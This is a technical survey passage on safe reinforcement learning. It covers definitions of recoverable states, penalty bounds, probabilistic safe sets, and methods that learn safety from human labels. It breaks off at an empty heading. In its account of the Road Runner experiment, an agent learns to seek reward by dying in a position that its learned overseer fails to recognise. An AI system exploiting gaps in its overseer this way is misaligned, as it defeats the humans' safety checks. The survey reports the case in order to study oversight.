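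Neither experiment produced a fatal transition, and both covered a large part of the states that an agent can explore safely. The agent explored less with the learned backup policy than with the hand-written rule. The learned policy recovered less well, so the safety function rejected actions earlier than necessary. Policies trained on the collected data earned between 1.132 and 1.166 per step, so the caution reduced reward little, if at all. But BurnSim has only two variables and no randomness. Hans and colleagues left plants with many variables, and errors in the safety function, to later work.

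### The same words for different sets

"Truly safe" and "marginally safe" are descriptions, not standard terms, and even the word "safe" has no fixed meaning in the literature. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, follow control theory and call every state outside the unsafe set safe, including those that inevitably lead to failure. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, reserve the word for recoverable states. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) likewise calls a state unsafe if no policy can guarantee to avoid failure. Two states of the car that differ by one metre show how far the labels diverge:

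| Source | (6, 4), already lost | (7, 4), can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Eisele and colleagues | safe, but unviable | safe and viable |
| Thomas and colleagues | irrecoverable, so unsafe | safe |
| *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* | unsafe | safe |
| Hans and colleagues | supercritical | critical |

Some boundaries depend on the policy. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines a policy's *feasible set* as the states from which that policy stays safe. For example, the timid policy from the first section holds its speed until it is one metre from the wall, so (4, 3) is outside its feasible set, although another policy could stop in time. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) uses "recoverable" only for states outside the feasible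 set from which some sequence of actions leads back into it. The state (4, 3) is recoverable because braking twice leads to (1, 1), where the timid policy can take over. The state (10, 0) is not recoverable in this sense because the timid policy is already safe there.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) defines a state as recoverable if a given backup policy can return the system to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. A poor backup policy or a short time limit excludes some states that are truly recoverable, as happened with the learned backup policy for the turbine.

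Other definitions require that the agent be able to return to certain states. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) calls a state completely safe only if the agent can also return from it to the set where it started. Under this definition, a car that cannot reverse would never be allowed to set off. Hans and colleagues require a safe policy to lead from every critical state to a safe one, but the car parked at one metre can never reach a safe state. Such requirements suit a turbine, which can always return to a low fuel level, better than a task that moves in one direction.

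A few papers avoid the problem by assumption. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that a safe sequence of actions exists from every state in the safe set. In the car example, the set d > v(v − 1)/2 satisfies this assumption, but d > 0 does not. Someone must therefore remove the irrecoverable states from the safe set before the method can be used.

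### A penalty that covers irrecoverable states

Thomas and colleagues ask the engineer to mark only the violations, such as a robot falling over, because identifying the irrecoverable states would require knowing the dynamics. They assume that from any irrecoverable state, a violation follows within H* steps, whatever the agent does. For a car, H* cannot exceed the time it needs to stop. If the car's top speed is 4 m/s, H* is 3, the number of rounds the recursion needed.

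In their model, an agent that enters the unsafe set stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. They prove that the best policy never chooses an action that leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state if a safe action is available and

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. The proof compares the most attractive way to fail with the least attractive way to stay safe. A doomed agent can at best collect r_max for H* steps and then pays C forever. A safe agent can at worst collect r_min forever. Multiplying both totals by 1 − γ shows that the safe agent is better off if

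$$(1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*} C < r_{\min},$$

and solving for C gives the condition.

The car's reward is −1 per second until it has parked and 0 afterwards. With γ = 0.99 and H* = 3, any C above 1.03 is enough. Since the car is penalized by C at every step after the crash, this is equivalent to a single penalty of about 103. The required C increases with the horizon because discounting reduces the weight of distant violations. It is 2.7 if a crash can happen up to 100 steps after it becomes unavoidable, and about 152 if it can happen up to 500 steps after.

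Massiani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for systems without randomness. They prove that some finite penalty always makes the best policy both safe and optimal for the task, and that any larger penalty also works. But the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and a needlessly large one can interfere with exploration.

Both results describe only the best policy, so they don't cover the policies an agent tries while learning. In the Pong experiments of Saunders and colleagues, a penalty larger than any possible reward did not stop the catastrophes. Thomas and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a model of the dynamics and practise in it. Their algorithm simulates ten steps ahead from states it has visited, so it can encounter many violations in simulation before causing them in the environment. It still needs initial real data, which it collects with a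 random policy.

A further theorem identifies actions that are certain to be safe, provided the model's predictions always include the true next state and the agent plans for the worst of them. In practice, planning for the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore, so the researchers averaged over the predictions instead, which the guarantee does not cover. In tests on four simulated robots, the averaging version earned rewards similar to or higher than those of several model-free methods, including Recovery RL, and caused a fraction of their violations. Larger values of C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

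### Looking only one step ahead

A person can often say which actions lead straight into danger, but stopping the recursion after that one round can miss every marginally safe state of a fast car. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calls a state *safety-critical* if at least one action could lead into the unsafe set in the next step. At 4 m/s, accelerating covers 5 m, so the safety-critical states are those with d ≤ 5. All of these are already irrecoverable, while the marginally safe states are those from 7 to 15 m.

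The definition works in their setting because they also assume that every safety-critical state has at least one safe action. An agent can then always avoid the unsafe set for one more step, and therefore forever, so no state is irrecoverable and the safety-critical states are exactly the marginally safe ones. The assumption fails for the car at (3, 4), where every action ends in the wall. It usually holds for a character that walks around a grid one square at a time, with no momentum.

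Anisimov and colleagues use these states to keep a policy safe on an old task while it learns a new one. They compute a region of neural-network parameters around the original policy in which every policy chooses a safe action in every safety-critical state. After each training step, they move the parameters back into the region if they have left it. One of their tests was Frozen Lake, a grid world with holes in the ice, where the new task had the holes in different places. The table gives averages over ten training runs for the old task:

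| Method | Safety-critical states with a safe action chosen | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important parameters | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

All three methods solved the new task every time. In a second grid world with poisoned apples, the two methods other than SafeAdapt chose an unsafe action in 7% of safety-critical states on average. None of their test episodes contained a violation, so counting violations along the policy's usual path would have missed these errors. SafeAdapt's guarantee covers only the old task, and only an agent that always takes its top-rated action, so it would not protect an agent that explores at random.

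### When actions have random effects

When transitions are probabilistic, Xiong and colleagues take the strictest view and call a state *potentially unsafe* if every action has some chance, however small, of leading to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state.

Suppose the road is wet and braking fails one time in a hundred, leaving the speed unchanged. If the run has no time limit, a moving car is irrecoverable at every distance, because the brakes could fail every time. A stationary car is recoverable only as long as it never sets off. The strict definition would therefore forbid most driving, but it makes sense for short runs or for systems in which some transitions are impossible.

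Most definitions therefore accept a small risk ε. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, define the *maximal probabilistic safe set* as

$$S^*(\varepsilon) = \Big\{\, s : \inf_{\pi} P_\pi(\text{a violation ever occurs} \mid s) < \varepsilon \,\Big\},$$

the states from which the best available policy keeps the risk of any future violation below ε. It replaces the recoverable set. A state is truly safe if the best policy can still keep the risk below ε after every possible action, and marginally safe if at least one action makes this impossible.

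For the car on the wet road at 4 m/s, the best policy is to brake until the car stops. Each failure at speed v costs another v metres, so the risk depends on how many failures the car can afford:

| Distance (m) | Lowest possible risk of a crash |
|---|---|
| 7 | 3.9% |
| 8 | 3.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.04% |
| 11 | 0.06% |

With ε = 5%, the recoverable states begin at 7 m, as on a dry road. With ε = 1%, they begin at 11 m. The boundary now depends on how much risk is considered acceptable as well as on the dynamics.

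Papers also vary this definition by adding probabilities. Thomas and colleagues call a state *p-irrecoverable* if even the best policy has at least a probability p of a violation, but they tested only the deterministic version. Eisele and colleagues require safety with probability at least 1 − δ over a limited number of steps. Their model allows random disturbances of any size, so it cannot support a claim of safety over unlimited time. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) assigns each policy a probabilistic safe set and expands it during learning, an approach relevant to the later discussion of excessive caution.

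A small risk at each step can add up to a large risk over a whole run. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) therefore applies its probability limit to the whole run, which is stricter than applying the same limit to each step.

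The same problem arises when an agent keeps returning to risky states. A car that approaches the wall 100 times, with a 1% risk each time, also has a probability of about 63% of crashing at least once, even if it never enters a state with a risk above 1%. Goodall and Belardinelli solve this by giving each step its own risk limit and requiring the limits to add up to no more than ε. For a run of T steps, each limit can be ε/T, so a total risk of 5% over 1,000 steps allows 0.005% per step. For an unlimited run, the limits have to shrink, for example to ε/2, ε/4, ε/8. By the tenth step, the limit is less than a thousandth of ε, and the agent has to act almost as if no risk were acceptable.

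Computing any of these sets requires the transition probabilities, or at least a list of possible next states, and an agent often has neither at the start. Xiong and colleagues study how much an agent violates safety constraints while learning them. Each state has an unknown cost, which the agent observes with noise when it visits. The total violation is the sum, over all training steps, of any amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold. Low costs at other steps cannot offset a high one, although they could under a constraint on the average cost.

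The SUCBVI algorithm starts from the assumption that no action leads to an unsafe state. Whenever the agent observes a new transition, the algorithm adds the resulting state to its list of possible next states. Before every episode, it repeats the backward recursion with the current list and excludes the actions that now appear unsafe. Total violations grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average per step falls towards zero. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed margin, the total has a bound that does not depend on training length, apart from logarithmic factors.

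The initial optimism is the opposite of Hans and colleagues' gradual expansion, so the agent discovers dangers by running into them. Xiong and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable, because any algorithm that learns to perform well in every environment of this type must, in at least one of them, accumulate violations that also grow with the square root of the number of steps.

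## Learning the safe set from human labels and interventions

People can often recognise a danger even when they cannot write a rule for it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a surgical robot pressing on soft tissue. Nobody has a good inequality for how hard the robot may press, but a surgeon might see at once that it is pressing too hard. Several methods use such judgements to train a *classifier*, a program that sorts new cases into safe and unsafe when nobody is watching.

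### What people label and what the classifier learns

The person watches the game screen, a video or the robot itself, and labels what they see. They can label a state, such as a car that has left the road, or, more precisely, an action in a state. For example, when the car is at (4, 3), braking is safe but accelerating is not, and a label on the state alone can't capture that difference. Labeling a whole run takes the least effort, but it doesn't show which of perhaps a thousand steps made the run unsafe.

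The classifier is usually a neural network that receives a state, or a state and an action, and returns a number p between 0 and 1. This is its estimate of the chance that the person would call the case unsafe. If y is 1 for an unsafe label and 0 for a safe one, training lowers the average of

$$-\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big].$$

An unsafe example adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gives it a 0.9 probability of being unsafe, and 2.3 if the network gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes count most. After training, the designer chooses a threshold, and the program treats every case with a higher probability as unsafe. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed dangers but raises more false alarms.

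Catastrophes are usually rare, which makes a classifier's overall accuracy misleading. In the Pong experiment of Saunders and colleagues, about one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe. Suppose a classifier recognises 99% of these attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the safe observations. These two rates are invented, but they would be good results for most classifiers. In 16,600 observations, it produces the following counts:

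| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 165 | 16,335 | 16,500 |
| Total | 264 | 16,336 | 16,600 |

The classifier is right 99.0% of the time, less often than a program that never flags anything, which would be right 99.4% of the time but miss all 100 catastrophes. Most of the classifier's alarms are false, since only 99 of the 264 observations it flags are catastrophic.

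Suppose the designer lowers the threshold until the classifier catches all 100 catastrophes, and it now flags 5% of the safe observations. False alarms rise from 165 to 825, so preventing the last catastrophe requires 660 more needless interventions. That is worthwhile if the catastrophe is a robot hitting someone, but an agent may be unable to learn its task if the program keeps blocking actions the task requires. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn.

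False alarms make up an even larger share of all alarms as the agent improves. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempt to cause one. At the original error rates, the classifier would raise about 100,000 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

### A driving instructor's labels

In *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) trained an early system of this kind to steer a car in the racing game Assetto Corsa from screen images alone. The car drove at a constant 50 km/h on an empty track, and the agent could steer left, steer right or do nothing. Hilleli and El-Yaniv first recorded about two hours of human driving and trained a policy to imitate it.

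A human instructor then drove again, alternating between safe driving and driving on or beyond the edge of the road. Images of the car on the road and facing the right way received the label 1, and all others received −1. This method avoids the shortage of dangerous examples because the instructor produces them on purpose, though few people would do so in a real car. A *safety network* learned from these labels to rate each image between −1 and 1. Whenever the rating fell below a threshold during reinforcement learning, the imitation policy took over as the conservative policy until the car was out of danger.

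The table gives the average number of accidents per epoch, a block of 15,000 frames:

| Agent | Epochs 0–3 | Epochs 3–12 | Epochs 12–39 | Epochs 39–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 116.6 | 104.7 | 68.5 | 41.0 |
| Start from the imitation policy | 67.0 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 |
| Start from the imitation policy, with safety network | 47.0 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 23.3 |

Over all 120 epochs, this comes to about 6,200 accidents for the agent that started from the imitation policy and about 3,400 with the safety network added. Starting from human driving helped mostly at the beginning, while the safety network helped throughout.

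The method still failed to prevent more than half of the accidents. One possible reason is that the labels described where the car was, not whether it could still recover. A car heading for the edge at a sharp angle counted as safe until it got there. The conservative policy also only imitated a person who had been racing.

The number of labels matters too. Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained a second network to recognise whether the car was in the correct lane, and used its output as the reward. With about 30,000 labelled images, or one hour of driving, the network classified 97% of new images correctly. With a fifth of the data, it classified 66% correctly, and the agent trained on its output performed worse.

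### Blocking catastrophes before they happen

In work by Saunders and colleagues, a human overseer saw the game and the agent's proposed action at each step, and could block the action before it took effect. If the overseer blocked it, the program carried out a safe action instead and penalized the agent. The program also stored every state and action with the overseer's decision. The researchers used these records to train a network called the Blocker to imitate the overseer. Once the Blocker did well on records held back from training, it replaced the overseer. It was kept in place permanently because an agent can forget what it has learned about catastrophes.

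Two of the researchers acted as overseers. They watched for about four and a half hours with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed. The results differed between the three games:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with human and Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
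| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the overseers needed no skill at the games. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier, and it could be too late to recover by the time an overseer noticed the danger.

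In Pong, the Blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on. It even stopped every attempt by an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because the game rewards the catastrophe. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented most of these deaths at first. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to prevent these deaths, presumably because the position looked unlike its training images, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

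The confusion matrix does not show this problem because it counts errors on a fixed dataset. An agent that earns reward from a missed case will return to it repeatedly, so a classifier with a 1% miss rate can still allow thousands of violations.

Another, simpler fault was that some of the Blocker's 20,000 training frames had wrong labels. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting these labels and retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

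Human time limits the method most. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where t_human is the time per judgement, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 gives about 4.4 hours. If the agent had already known how to avoid most catastrophes, ρ would have been about 100,000 and the same 120 examples would have taken around 110 days. Careful agents are therefore the most expensive to label. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, the researchers estimate at least a year of watching.

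They suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar states, or using agents that seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulator. The next section covers another option, asking people about imagined behaviour.

### A guarantee from yes-or-no answers

The Blocker had to classify actions even in parts of the screen that were missing from its training data. A more cautious program would avoid any action whose safety the labels leave undecided. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents an algorithm called SABRE that does this. SABRE starts with a class of candidate safety rules and one policy that is known to be safe, such as standing still. Between runs, it requests safety labels for particular actions in states it has already visited, and it discards every candidate rule that contradicts a label. The agent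 may take an action only if all the remaining rules classify it as safe.

Suppose the car is moving at 4 m/s and the question is whether it may accelerate. The candidates are all rules of the form "safe from b metres onwards", where b is a whole number. A person has answered no for 8 m and yes for 20 m, so the distances from 9 to 19 m are undecided. The person then answers no at 14 m, yes at 17 m, no at 15 m and yes at 16 m. These answers put the boundary at 16 m, which matches the boundary of the truly safe states calculated in the previous section, without the agent having to test it by accelerating.

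SABRE chooses its questions by exploring rather than by halving the range. It trains a policy to reach states where the candidates disagree, using only actions it knows to be safe. It then asks about the undecided actions in those states and repeats the process. An agent that pursued its task and asked only when unsure might rarely visit those states. When few undecided states are left within reach, SABRE trains the final policy for reward.

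Bennett and colleagues prove that the agent is certain to take no unsafe action during training, and that its final policy is close to the best safe policy with high probability. The number of training runs grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall in return, but the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the runs by at least ten but only roughly doubles the questions. In a small simulated task with four actions and five steps per run, SABRE took no unsafe action in 7,000 runs and needed labels, which the simulation supplied, for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered.

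The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true rule must be among the candidates, the starting policy must be safe, and every answer must be correct. The performance result also requires an underlying learning algorithm that can optimise any reward it is given. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on the first two assumptions a major limitation.

A single wrong answer can cause a crash. If the person says yes at 14 m, SABRE discards every rule with a later boundary and lets the car accelerate there. The car then reaches (9, 5), which is irrecoverable. The person also has to think more than one second ahead. Accelerating at (6, 4) leaves the car one metre from the wall, so someone who looks only at the immediate result might call it safe.

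### One label for a whole run

Labelling individual actions takes a lot of time, so some researchers ask for one label per run and use a program to work out which steps were responsible for it, which is called *credit assignment*. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a method called RLSF. The program divides a complete run into segments, and an evaluator who sees the whole run marks a segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state.

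In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that its steps are safe. But the product of many such numbers is close to zero. For 1,000 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, it is about 0.004%, and training on such small numbers is unstable. RLSF therefore copies the segment's label to every step in it and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate approaches

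$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where n_safe and n_unsafe count how often the state and action occur in segments labelled safe and unsafe. RLSF treats the pair as unsafe if this value is below one half.

If the labels are correct, an unsafe step never occurs in a segment labelled safe, so RLSF classifies every unsafe step in the data as unsafe. But it can also classify safe steps as unsafe. Suppose ten runs of the car begin with the same action at (10, 0), and six of them end in a crash because of later mistakes. The first step has a value of 0.4, so RLSF classifies it as unsafe. Since all the errors are safe steps classified as unsafe, a policy that meets the cost limit under the learned labels also meets it under the true ones. Shorter segments reduce these errors, but only one-step segments eliminate them, and then the evaluator has to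 label every step again.

To reduce the number of labels, RLSF shows the evaluator a run only if it contains enough new states. The evaluator therefore gets fewer questions as the agent finds fewer new states. In one comparison, this approach used about 1,950 questions and did better than selecting runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty with a budget of 2,000.

A script supplied the labels in these experiments. In seven of eleven benchmark tasks, RLSF performed at least about 80% as well as the best run of an algorithm that knew the true costs. In Point Circle, where a simulated robot must stay within a boundary, 1.9% of RLSF's steps were violations, compared with 0.4% with known costs and 11% and 35% for two other methods that learned from feedback.

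The tasks with small obstacles still needed a label for every step, because the robot touched the obstacles too briefly for longer segments to be useful. The highway driving tasks also needed a label for every step, because an untrained policy was so dangerous that every longer segment would have been unsafe. RLSF collects its labels after the agent has acted and has no conservative policy, so it learns from violations but does not block them.

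Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, divide the blame differently. Their method, TraCeS, estimates after every step how likely the run is to count as safe so far. The score of a step is the new probability divided by the previous one, as in this invented run:

| Step | Probability that the run is safe so far | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
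| 4 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

Multiplying the scores gives the probability for the whole run, 0.39, and step 3 accounts for most of the reduction. No score can exceed 1, because the method assumes that good behaviour later cannot undo a violation. That assumption is reasonable for a collision. RLSF must be given the cost limit in advance, while TraCeS learns it from the labels, which again come from a script.

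The TraCeS scores depend on the whole run so far, so an unsafe set based on them would need the relevant history in the state, as with the hospital robot.

### A region around a few marked failures

A few dozen labels may be too few to train a neural network. Feldman and colleagues use a simpler rule that treats a state as suspect if it is close to a failure a person has marked. They also prove how many future failures the suspect region will contain.

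A person watches runs of a fixed policy and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The states in which the person stopped the runs are the marked failures x₁, …, x_N. For each of them, the program calculates α_i, the distance to the nearest other marked failure, and sorts these distances. If the designer accepts a miss rate of ε, the radius r is the k-th smallest distance, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil .$$

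The brackets mean rounding up. The suspect region consists of all states within r of a marked failure, and it contains the next failure of the same policy with probability at least 1 − ε. This method is a form of *conformal prediction*, which derives such guarantees by ranking past cases.

The proof adds the next failure to the N old ones and scores each of the N + 1 by its distance to the nearest other failure. All N + 1 come independently from the same policy, so the new failure's score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(N + 1), or more if there are ties, and k is chosen to make this probability at least 1 − ε.

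Unlike the distances α_i, the old failures' scores include the new failure as a possible neighbour. Removing a possible neighbour cannot reduce the distance to the nearest one. The radius r is therefore at least the k-th smallest of the old failures' scores, so the region contains the new failure whenever its score is among the k smallest.

For example, suppose a person stops four runs of the car at 2, 3, 6 and 9 m from the wall, and the program considers only distance. The distances from these points to their nearest neighbours are 1, 1, 3 and 3 m. With ε = 40%, k is 3 and r is 3 m, so the region covers everything up to 12 m. With ε = 60%, k is 2 and r is 1 m, so the region consists of three bands, from 1 to 4 m, 5 to 7 m and 8 to 10 m. A lower miss rate requires more marked failures, because k cannot exceed N. With 25 marked failures, the lowest possible ε is 1/26, or 3.8%, and a miss rate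 of 1% requires 99.

A warning system can sound an alarm whenever the policy enters the region. Every failed run ends in a failure state, so at most a share ε of failed runs will have no alarm. But under the theorem, an alarm that sounds only in the failure state still counts, and by then it may be too late to act. The person therefore has to stop runs early, while the conservative policy can still help. Feldman and colleagues also suggest marking the state several steps before the failure.

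The guarantee does not limit false alarms, since a region that covers almost every state would satisfy it. Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms by also measuring how far a state is from states in safe runs. The stated coverage is an average over many possible sets of marked failures, so the region built from a particular set of 25 may cover less.

The guarantee fails when the policy changes. Feldman and colleagues simulated a quadcopter drone whose planner had no information about the obstacles in a room. It crashed in 52% of runs. They built a region from 25 crashes with ε = 10% and tested several ways of using it, with 50 runs each. When they made the planner avoid the region, the drone still crashed in 32% of runs, now at the corners of the obstacles. These new crashes all fell outside the region, because the region was the planner's only information about the obstacles.

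They had more success when they left the original policy unchanged until its plan entered the region. A backup policy then steered the drone towards recorded safe flights, and crashes fell to 14%. The original policy behaves as before until the alarm, so the alarm still has to detect the same kinds of failure the person marked.

This limits the method in reinforcement learning, where the task policy changes with every update. Feldman and colleagues also bound the loss of coverage. Let D be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of failures, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of states. Coverage falls by at most

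$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,(2D - D^2).$$

With 25 marked failures and D = 0.1, the guarantee drops by at most 18 percentage points, for example from 95% to about 77%. In another simulation, the warning system missed many more crashes when none of the marked failures came from one side of the room. The miss rate stayed close to the intended 5% when a quarter of the runs used for labelling started on that side.

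The method also worked with human labels. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated videos of a drone flying towards a gate and stopped 45 of them when the drone seemed unlikely to get through. The researchers repeatedly built the warning system from 30 of the stopped runs and 100 safe ones, and tested it on the rest. The average miss rate stayed below ε.

### Yes-or-no labels or numbers

A number can contain more information than a yes or no. In the SABRE example, the answers at 8 m and 20 m left eleven distances undecided. If the person had instead given safety margins of −7 and +5, and the margin were known to change linearly with distance, the boundary would be at 15 m. Bennett and colleagues use a similar comparison to show why binary labels make the problem harder. However, Chirra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave less consistent feedback when they had to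 use numbers.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *CERTIFIED SAFETY CURATION*, tested both binary and numeric labels. For each of fifteen simulated tasks, they labelled 200 recorded runs by whether the total cost exceeded a budget. A classifier trained on these labels selected runs it predicted to be safe, and a new policy learned to imitate them. The policy stayed within the budget on eleven of the fifteen tasks. Replacing the binary labels with numeric costs did not improve this result. With between 50 and 400 binary labels, the number of tasks on which the policy stayed within the budget varied only from eleven to thirteen.

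Their main method learned from comparisons of short clips and used the 200 labels only to check the selection. It was safe on twelve tasks. Imitating only runs that truly stayed within the budget requires a correct label for every run, and it was also safe on twelve, so the type of label was probably not the main obstacle. On the other three tasks, even imitating the truly safe runs produced an unsafe policy. A different selection of runs solved one of these, but no selection worked on the other two, so better labels alone could not have solved them.

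This is compatible with the argument for numbers because Haroon and Fleming's classifier only had to pick out good runs from existing data, while SABRE has to locate a boundary before the agent crosses it. The costs came from the benchmark and contained no human error, so the experiment does not show how well people would do with either kind of label.

### Wrong labels, late reactions and disagreement

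Only three of these studies trained a system on human safety judgements:

| Study | What the label covers | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Hilleli and El-Yaniv | A state | A human driving instructor |
| Saunders and colleagues | An action in a state | Two of the researchers |
| Bennett and colleagues | An action in a state | The simulation |
| Chirra and colleagues | A segment, from one step to a whole run | A script |
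| Low and Kumar | A whole or partial run | A script |
| Feldman and colleagues | The moment a run becomes unsafe | One researcher for the gate videos, automatic collision detection for the obstacle simulations |
| Haroon and Fleming | A whole run or a comparison of two clips | The benchmark's cost function |

The 20-minute correction in Road Runner is the clearest measurement of how much harm human errors can do. The overseers watched for hours to produce the 20,000 frames, and they may have been tired, slow to react or unsure about some cases. The experiment does not separate these causes, so it does not show how much fatigue contributed. Haroon and Fleming found that adding noise to their simulated labels made the selection of safe runs less precise, but artificial noise may not resemble the mistakes of a tired person.

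If the overseer reacts late, the learned safe set can include states from which the agent can no longer avoid an accident. At 4 m/s, the car can still stop when it is 7 m from the wall. If the overseer reacts one second late and the car keeps its speed, it is 3 m away and can no longer avoid the wall. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to raise the alarm at 3 m. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down to give the overseers time to react, and note that their method can't be used for tasks that are fast by nature. Labelling recordings removes the time pressure, but by then the agent has already acted, so the first failures have to happen in simulation or somewhere they do little damage. If the delay is roughly constant, moving each label back by a fixed number of steps can correct for it.

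People can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. One person may be comfortable with a drone flying past quickly when another is not. Feldman and colleagues propose building a separate suspect region from each person's labels and checking whether it contains about 1 − ε of the failures the other person marked. If both regions pass, the labels can be combined. Otherwise, the system can avoid both regions, which respects both people's limits but leaves the agent less room to act. This proposed check does not measure how often people disagree in practice.

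## Asking people to judge imagined situations

A person can label a dangerous state only after seeing it, so if the agent has to visit the state first, the label comes after the harm. Saunders and colleagues avoided this by having someone block bad actions as they happened, but when catastrophes are rare, that person may have to watch for months. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, instead describe a program that learns to simulate the environment, generates situations in the simulation and asks a person about them. The agent acts in the real environment only once the person is satisfied with what the program has learned from the answers.

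### How ReQueST builds a question

The method is ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, set it out in full. It starts with recordings of an agent in the environment, from which the program learns how runs begin and which state follows each action. The second part is the *dynamics model*. Together they give the probability of a whole run τ:

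$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0) \prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

If the states are images, one network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and another turns such lists back into pictures that a person can judge.

The program then searches for a run worth asking about, by maximising

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

J scores how useful the question would be, and the other term penalises runs that the model considers implausible. A larger λ keeps the questions more realistic. ReQueST uses four different scores and generates a separate run for each. In a driving game, they produced these clips:

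| What J rewards | What the clip shows | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between several reward models | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down | The answer is likely to change the predictions |
| High predicted reward | The car follows the road and takes a bend | The person can catch bad behaviour that the model rates highly |
| Low predicted reward | The car leaves the road as fast as possible | Unsafe examples are otherwise rare |
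| Distance from earlier examples | The car stands still | The training data mostly shows moving cars |

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Four networks learn to predict the label, and their average probabilities determine the predicted reward:

$$\hat r = p_{\text{good}}R_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{neutral}}R_{\text{neutral}} + p_{\text{unsafe}}R_{\text{unsafe}}$$

The designer chooses the three constants, which matter as much as the labels. Reddy and colleagues used 1, 0 and −10 in a navigation task and 10, 0 and −1 in the driving game. Suppose the networks assign a step a 30% chance of being good, 50% neutral and 20% unsafe. Its predicted reward is −1.7 with the navigation constants and +2.8 with the driving constants, so the same probabilities can discourage or encourage the step depending on the constants. ReQueST has no conservative policy to block it.

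After each round of answers, the program retrains the networks and generates new questions. When the person is satisfied, the agent starts work using *model predictive control*. It simulates possible sequences of actions with the dynamics model, picks the one with the highest total predicted reward, carries out the first part, and then plans again.

### Results with simulated users

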